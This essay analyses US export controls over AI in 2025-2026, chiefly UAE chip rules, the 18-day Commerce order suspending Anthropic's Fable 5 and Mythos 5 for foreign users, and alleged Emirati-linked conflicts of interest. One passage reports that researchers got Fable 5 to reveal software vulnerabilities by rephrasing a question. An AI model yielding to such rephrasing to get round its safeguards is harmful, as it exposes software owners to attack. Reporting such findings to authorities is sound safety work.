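Like Iran, the US government can interrupt an AI service in the Gulf. It decides which foreign buyers may have advanced American chips, and in June 2026 it also claimed the power to decide which foreigners may use a model. It can review some foreign shareholders too. As a lab does more business with other governments, more of its revenue and computing depends on US permission.

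### From a worldwide rule to licence-free chips

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world. Close allies had broad exemptions, while the rule capped the computing power that most other countries, including the UAE, could import. The rule also covered model weights.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before the Abu Dhabi campus was unveiled. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The withdrawal removed the ceiling, but sellers still needed licences to export to the UAE. The worldwide licence requirement is still in the regulations, and the department has only stopped enforcing it for most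 destinations, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The exceptions included countries on a list of missile technology concerns, among them the UAE.

G42 waited six months after the US-UAE framework for its licence, which covered at most 35,000 chips, or 7% of the framework's reported annual limit. The Commerce Department approved the same number for the Saudi company Humain on the same day. Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* reports that people familiar with the approvals would not describe the security conditions, so outsiders cannot check whether G42 is meeting them.

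On 10 July 2026, the department dropped the licence requirement for the UAE's government and a list of approved companies.

| Recipient in the UAE | Does it need a licence for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No |
| MGX | Yes, but the department intends to review applications favourably |
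| Anthropic, Emirati state-owned companies and others not on the list | Yes, unless the department approves them |

The November 2025 licence covered only about a third of the chips in the first phase of Stargate UAE. Since July, the rule has let G42, OpenAI and Oracle import the rest without a licence, whichever of them owns the chips. It sets no maximum number of chips and does not repeat the security and reporting conditions of November 2025, though the department may have kept those conditions in private agreements.

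Every end user of the chips must be on the approved list, and the older restrictions on particular users and purposes still apply. Anthropic is not on the list, probably because it has no announced data centre in the UAE, but it could apply to join.

The department justified the change partly by the UAE's help in the war with Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is now the only country in its export group that belongs to none of the international export control regimes, and that the group includes neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia. Licences for companies like G42 had been contentious, but a former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new rule left no room for debate about them within the administration.

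G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their approval. The rule does not specify what becoming a U.S. company would involve. The deadline gives the US government some leverage over G42 even without individual licences. The department could also reverse the whole rule quickly, because export law let it skip public consultation and bring the rule into force the day it was announced.

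### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Until June 2026, labs mainly worried about American controls on chips. Foreigners could generally use American models over the internet without an export licence.

That changed with Anthropic's two newest models: Claude Fable 5, which was open to the public, and the more capable Claude Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest outside shareholder, reportedly got Fable 5 to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took the finding to the White House. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) notes that Amazon also sells rival models, though it may simply have found the result alarming.

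On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, in any country. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running.

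Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to named Chinese buyers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the American law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

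The department already had both powers, but it was stretching them. It had never treated a model itself as a controlled item. It also counted using the model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The department was also using a rule about hostile intelligence agencies to bar users in every allied country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order exceeded the department's authority.

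Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every lab would stop almost all new releases. Dozens of security executives signed a letter supporting part of this argument, calling the capability normal in any model that can write secure code. They also objected on practical grounds, because companies were using the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

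Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share. The government's fear was plausible, since Anthropic had restricted an earlier Mythos model in April. But the order was much broader than the danger Lutnick described. He was worried about Chinese and Russian spies, yet the order also cut off people like a nurse in Manchester or a Canadian engineer in California.

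The department relaxed the order on 26 June by allowing selected "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic gave access to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments.

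Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No statute requires an American lab to get approval before releasing a model, but for those 18 days Anthropic needed it in practice. The Tunisian technology site Noqta reports that Lutnick also reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend a lab's main product with little warning.

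### The Trump family's cryptocurrency business

Washington's power over chips is a better safeguard if officials base their decisions on security. Democrats in Congress allege that Emirati money influenced those decisions. World Liberty Financial, the cryptocurrency company that Donald Trump and his sons launched in September 2024, received two large pieces of business from companies linked to Sheikh Tahnoon.

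The first was the sale of a 49% stake for $500 million, just before Trump's inauguration. *Senate Democrats Demand Hearing on Trump's UAE Crypto Deal* (2026), a post on the discussion site Drudge Retort, quotes a press account that the buyers would pay half up front, with $187 million of that half (about three-quarters) going to Trump family entities.

The second involved MGX, which used World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). USD1's issuer promises to exchange each token for a dollar. It can invest the dollars it receives and keep the interest. At 4% interest, it would earn about $80 million a year on $2 billion for as long as the holder kept the tokens.

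The chip decisions favouring the UAE came afterwards: the framework in May 2025, G42's approval that November, and the July 2026 rule, which included a promise to MGX. In June 2026, four Democratic senators demanded hearings and a national security review. After the July rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify. House Oversight Democrats' *Professionalized Corruption* (2026) had already argued that digital currencies let foreign interests pay the Trump family with almost no limit or public visibility. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) shows that the scrutiny was continuing in late November.

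Trump told reporters in February 2026 that his sons were handling the business and that he had not known about the investment. The White House has denied that Trump has a conflict of interest. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Warren's charge.

No published document or testimony shows that an official approved chips in return for the money. The timing is weak evidence, because the administration had other reasons to approve the chips. Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same number as G42 on the same day, and no comparable Saudi stake in World Liberty is publicly known. The July 2026 rule favoured the UAE alone, but by then the UAE had helped the United States in the Iran war. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the rule as a reward for that help.

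The sentence about MGX is harder to explain, because MGX is mainly an investor and the department gave no reason for singling it out in a rule about export controls. The department may just have been recognising that MGX pays for data centres. Even so, the president's family was in business with the man who chairs both MGX and G42 while the president's officials decided what those companies could buy, which is a conflict of interest whether or not it changed a decision.

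### What foreign governments did after the June order

The order applied equally to friendly and hostile governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and its British staff presumably lost access with everyone else. MGX had bought Anthropic shares the month before, but this gave it no more right to use the models than any other foreigner had.

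Politicians reacted quickly. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug it. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

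No foreign government is publicly known to have cancelled a contract with Anthropic over the order. They had little need to, because the older models still worked and the newer ones returned within three weeks. American labs also kept finding new customers, including Chile and Abu Dhabi, which both signed agreements with OpenAI that November.

The episode changed what a buyer can reasonably mean by "sovereign". Nolan describes sovereign AI as national control of the models, the computing infrastructure and the data. A data centre in Abu Dhabi running OpenAI's models can give the UAE control of the data and the building. That control would not have preserved access in June, because the order barred foreigners from using the models wherever the servers were. The table shows which parts of the supply Washington could in principle cut off.

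| What a government uses | The model | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| An American model on servers abroad | Yes | The buyer needs none of its own |
| An American model on local servers | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral's models in Europe | Not directly | Yes, if they run on American chips |
| A Chinese open model it has downloaded | No | Yes, if it runs on American chips |
| A model it has trained itself | No | Yes, if it runs on American chips |

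The Commerce Department could also restrict chip exports to allies by starting to enforce the worldwide licence requirement against Europe. Chips already installed there would keep working, so this would take effect more slowly than an order against a model.

European politicians mention Mistral, the French lab, most often as an alternative. It was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion when the order came, but its models lagged behind the American ones. Switching from Claude to Mistral would make a French ministry less dependent on Washington but would not free it from foreign influence. The ministry might depend slightly more on Abu Dhabi, whose fund MGX is helping to develop the French data centres in which Mistral gets priority.

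Chinese open models offer firmer protection against a cut-off, because nobody can withdraw a copy a government has downloaded. They are also getting better. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reports that, as the ban ended, a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity tests. But a government that uses a Chinese model has to trust that the developer has not trained it to favour China or write insecure code. The government may also have to wait for improvements, and Beijing could one day forbid the developer to share them.

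India began to debate both open models and models of its own. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, reports a proposal for a national fund of $5 billion a year. That is a large sum for a government but only about a ninth of the cash OpenAI expects to use up in 2026. The UAE is further along than most, since G42 has already built the Arabic model Jais, though it still buys from OpenAI and Microsoft.

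On 3 June, before the order, the European Commission proposed a package of laws to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The package involved an estimated €422 billion of investment in computing and chips over a decade, but the Commission had not settled who would pay. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong test of European control, and the economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble". Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, suggested that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models and work with like-minded countries, because the last few percentage points of performance may not be worth the cost.

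Most of these countries have therefore responded to the order with proposals and kept their American suppliers. This is a reasonable choice if cut-offs are rare and short. But government contracts are long. If the chance of a cut-off were 5% a year, the chance of at least one during a five-year contract would be

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%.$$

The 5% is a guess. A ministry could accept that risk for a tool that drafts letters if it had another model ready, but probably not for one that helps defend its power grid.

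### Protection and pressure

American control has improved security in at least one case. G42 gave up Chinese hardware and shareholdings because it feared American punishment and wanted American chips. No lab could have achieved that alone, since OpenAI had nothing to threaten G42 with and Microsoft wanted its business. The control worked because it targeted a specific company that knew what it had to do to satisfy Washington.

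The July 2026 rule gives up part of this advantage. Before chips arrive, officials reviewing a licence application can ask who will use them. Without licences, officials have to discover a problem afterwards, through inspections or intelligence. The Commerce Department has export control staff in the UAE and can still punish G42, but taking back 100,000 chips from a finished data centre is much harder than withholding them.

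The public evidence suggests that the June order protected less. If other models could find the same flaws, a spy who lost access to Fable 5 could use one of those. The order may still have led to better safeguards through the commitments Anthropic made. It is hard to judge from outside whether those safeguards were worth 18 days without the models.

The order, though, put far more pressure on Anthropic than any Gulf investor could. MGX probably has about 1% of the general vote there. The US government took Anthropic's best products off the market within hours, while the company was preparing its stock market listing. Fortune (2026) pointed out that open conflict with the administration could endanger that listing, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to make peace. Other labs were watching, and on 26 June, at the government's request but without any public order, another developer released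 its new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government.

Such pressure can push a lab toward safety as well as away from it. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use, and in June the Commerce Department wanted it to tighten its safeguards against hacking. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that the Commerce order lacked a fair and transparent legal process. A lab can plan for published rules, but it has to guess what might prompt an official to send a private letter, so it may avoid quarrels with the government on unrelated subjects.

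Foreign deals increase this exposure, because an order against foreign users costs a lab more when more of its customers are abroad. The lab also cannot guarantee a foreign government uninterrupted service, even by contract. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might give the US government more leverage for a while but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later.

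Fear of being cut off could also weaken the security of model weights. A government that worries about another order like the one in June has good reason to ask for a copy of the model that it can run without any connection to the United States. A lab that agreed would lose most of its control over the model. OpenAI's UAE service still relies on logins abroad, so a similar order could cut off its Emirati customers.
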